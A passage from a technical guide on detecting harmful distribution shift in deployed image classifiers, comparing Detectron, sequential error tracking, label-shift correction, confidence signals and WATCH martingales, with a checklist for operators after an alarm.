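4. Repeat the procedure on 100 sets of $k$ unseen normal images, and raise an alarm if the window's share exceeds the 95th percentile of theirs.

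A second version compares the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10.1 and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Each rate comes from 100 windows, so its standard error is at most 5 percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1: 10 images | 20 | 50 | Camelyon17: 10 images | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
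| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, softmax outputs | 7% | 5% | 12% | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| Ordinary group of classifiers, entropy | 33% | 52% | 68% | 14% | 26% | 82% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 54% | 83% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 56% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Training classifiers to disagree improved detection greatly on Camelyon17 with only ten images, but on CIFAR-10.1, with 10 or 20 images, an ordinary group of classifiers did almost as well. Both shifts lower accuracy, so these results show that Detectron detects harmful shifts from few images, but not whether it also flags harmless ones.

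Detectron needs the original training images and a round of training for every window. Too much training makes the test unreliable, because the classifiers eventually learn to disagree on normal images too. A calibration with 100 sets is also too small to set a false-alarm rate of 1 in 3,000. Detectron is therefore suited to follow-up tests at the 5% level, after a monitor that needs less compute has raised an alarm. The images on which the classifiers disagree first are worth labeling, because the deployed classifier tends to be wrong about them.

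### Tracking errors as labels arrive

If some correct labels arrive during operation, even late, the monitor can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, raise an alarm when

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

Here $U_0$ is an upper confidence bound on the error rate in normal operation, and $\varepsilon$ is the increase the operator will tolerate. $L_t$ is a lower confidence bound on the average error rate over the first $t$ labelled images, and holds for all $t$ simultaneously. If the two bounds fail with probabilities $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_0 + \delta_1$. An alarm for a harmless shift counts as a false alarm here, whereas a test on images alone would count it as a detection.

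Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on CIFAR-10 images with three levels of added fog. Their classifier returned a set of candidate labels meant to include the right one at least 90% of the time, and they tolerated a 5-point drop in that rate. Only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful. Fog did less damage when they made the sets larger, so whether a shift is harmful depends partly on how people use the output.

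The guarantee requires independent images, and the labelled ones must represent the rest. An operator who labels only easy pictures will underestimate the error rate. The running average can also respond slowly. If the error rate rises from 5% to 20% after 1,000 normal labelled images, the average takes another 500 to rise by 5 points, and the confidence bounds add further delay. Starting a new test at every image avoids this dilution but takes more computation and controls only the average run length before a false alarm. According to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay of a related method is inversely related to the increase in the classifier's average loss, so more harmful shifts tend to trigger an alarm sooner.

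Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by having a second network label the remaining images. They calculate the error rate from those machine labels, then correct it by the average difference between true and machine labels on the images that have both. A poor second network makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. The gain in their CIFAR-10 experiment was modest, about 40 steps out of 800. They also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which many operators would find too high.

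### Changes in the mix of classes

A change in class proportions and a dirty lens call for different responses. Roschewitz and colleagues developed a label-free method for medical images that distinguishes changes in class proportions, covariate shift and mixtures of the two. In outline, the method estimates the new proportions, adjusts the reference set to match them, and tests again.

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of peccary pictures "peccary", along with 5% of the others. If the true share of peccaries is $\pi$, the share of pictures labelled "peccary" is $0.9\pi + 0.05(1-\pi)$. When that share rises from 22% to 39%, the estimate of $\pi$ rises from 20% to 40%. The operator then draws a reference set with 40% peccaries and repeats the test. If the alarm disappears, the change in proportions probably explains it. In this example, the error rate rises only from 6% to 7%, so the shift is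 nearly harmless.

The estimate assumes that each class still looks the same. If fog makes the classifier mistake agoutis for peccaries, the estimated share will be wrong. A second test on the embeddings will probably raise an alarm, but with a small window it might not.

### Input shift and output confidence

The classifier's confidence may help interpret an alarm when no labels are available. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) studied a network that finds tumours by matching tissue images with written descriptions. The reference images came from three Camelyon17 hospitals that share a type of scanner, and the shifted images came from two other hospitals, each with a different scanner.

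Confidence here is twice the average distance between the predicted tumour probability and 0.5, so 0 means complete uncertainty and 1 means complete certainty. Performance is the AUROC for telling tumour images from normal ones.

| Change from the reference | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, relative to normal variation | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to normal variation | about 130 times | about 270 times |
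| Confidence | down 0.05 to 0.06 | up 0.09 to 0.12 |
| AUROC | down about 0.25 | up 0.03 to 0.06 |

The images from both hospitals had shifted substantially, and by one measure the harmless shift was twice as large as the harmful one. Confidence moved in the same direction as performance at both hospitals, but that is only two cases. Although Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each hospital, the batches overlap and share a scanner, so they are not independent evidence.

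Confidence can also be misleading. If a shift moved every predicted probability halfway towards 0.5, the confidence measure would halve, but the decisions and the AUROC would stay the same. A classifier can also make confident mistakes, so steady confidence does not show that it is still accurate. Falling confidence is still a good reason to label images soon.

### Adapting to mild shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that corrects for mild covariate shift and raises an alarm when the correction fails. For image classifiers, each labelled image's score is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. One test martingale uses bets on how that score ranks among the reference scores, and a second uses only the images.

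When the second martingale detects a change, WATCH trains a network to distinguish new images from reference ones. It uses the network's output to estimate the density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, which is how much more common an image like $x$ has become. It then weights each reference image in proportion to $w(x)$. If dim images used to make up a tenth of the total and now make up half, each dim reference image gets a weight of 5 and each of the others gets 0.56. The first martingale should not grow as long as the labelling rule has not changed and the weights are accurate.

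If both martingales grow, the likely cause is a covariate shift too strong to correct, such as images darker than any in the reference set. If only the first grows, the relation between images and labels has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with a standard martingale on brightened CIFAR-10 images. With the mildest brightening and more than half the images left clean, the standard martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. With the strongest brightening and 30% of the images left clean, WATCH did raise an alarm. Across all types of corruption at the highest severity, WATCH's average detection delay was 130 images, compared with 170 for the standard martingale.

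The comparison favours WATCH somewhat, because Prinster and colleagues mixed corrupted images into its validation set to improve the weights. An operator facing a new fault would not have such images in advance. WATCH also needs a correct label for every image it scores. When it raises no alarm, the reweighted scores still behave as expected, but the classifier may be making more mistakes than before.

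### What to do after an alarm

No label-free method here is reliable enough to settle whether a shift is harmful, so the operator should use the cheap checks to find the cause and labels to measure the damage:

1. Rule out a pipeline fault. Run some stored reference images through the live system and compare their features with the stored values. If they differ, the software has changed, for instance in how it resizes pictures or orders the colour channels. Look for blank, duplicated or missing frames too.
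2. Inspect the images, starting with the most unusual, and note which cameras and hours they come from. A fogged lens needs cleaning whatever the accuracy. Do not judge harm by eye, though. When Podkopaev and Ramdas altered handwritten digits, shifting them sideways looked the least serious change but did the most damage.
3. Check the mix of classes by adjusting the reference set and testing again.
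4. Label a random sample of images that arrived after the alarm, since the ones that triggered it may be unusual by chance. If accuracy is normally 95%, detecting a fall to 90% with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 150 independent images, or 25 minutes at ten seconds each. Detecting a fall to 85% takes about 45. Label some of the most unusual images as well, and count them separately.
5. Decide whether to continue, restrict, retrain or withdraw the model.

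The operator can continue if accuracy is still acceptable, including on the classes where mistakes are serious. If accuracy has fallen only for one camera or species, sending those pictures to a person may be enough. Retraining makes sense when the new conditions will last and there are enough labels. The operator should test the retrained model on later labelled images before using it, because automatic retraining lowered accuracy in Jeon and colleagues' camera-trap study. If mistakes are dangerous and the operator cannot confine them, the operator should withdraw the model until someone fixes the cause. A diagnostic system may need to stop earlier, while people are still labelling the sample.

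A harmless but lasting shift will keep triggering alarms, which can hide a second, harmful one. The operator should therefore renew the reference set once labels confirm that accuracy is acceptable and the new conditions are expected to last, as with a permanent change of scanner but not with a fogging lens. Retraining the model changes the features it produces from the same images, so the operator must then recompute the reference features and reset the threshold. The operator should also keep the old reference images, because comparing each new set with the first can reveal a slow drift that repeated renewals would hide.
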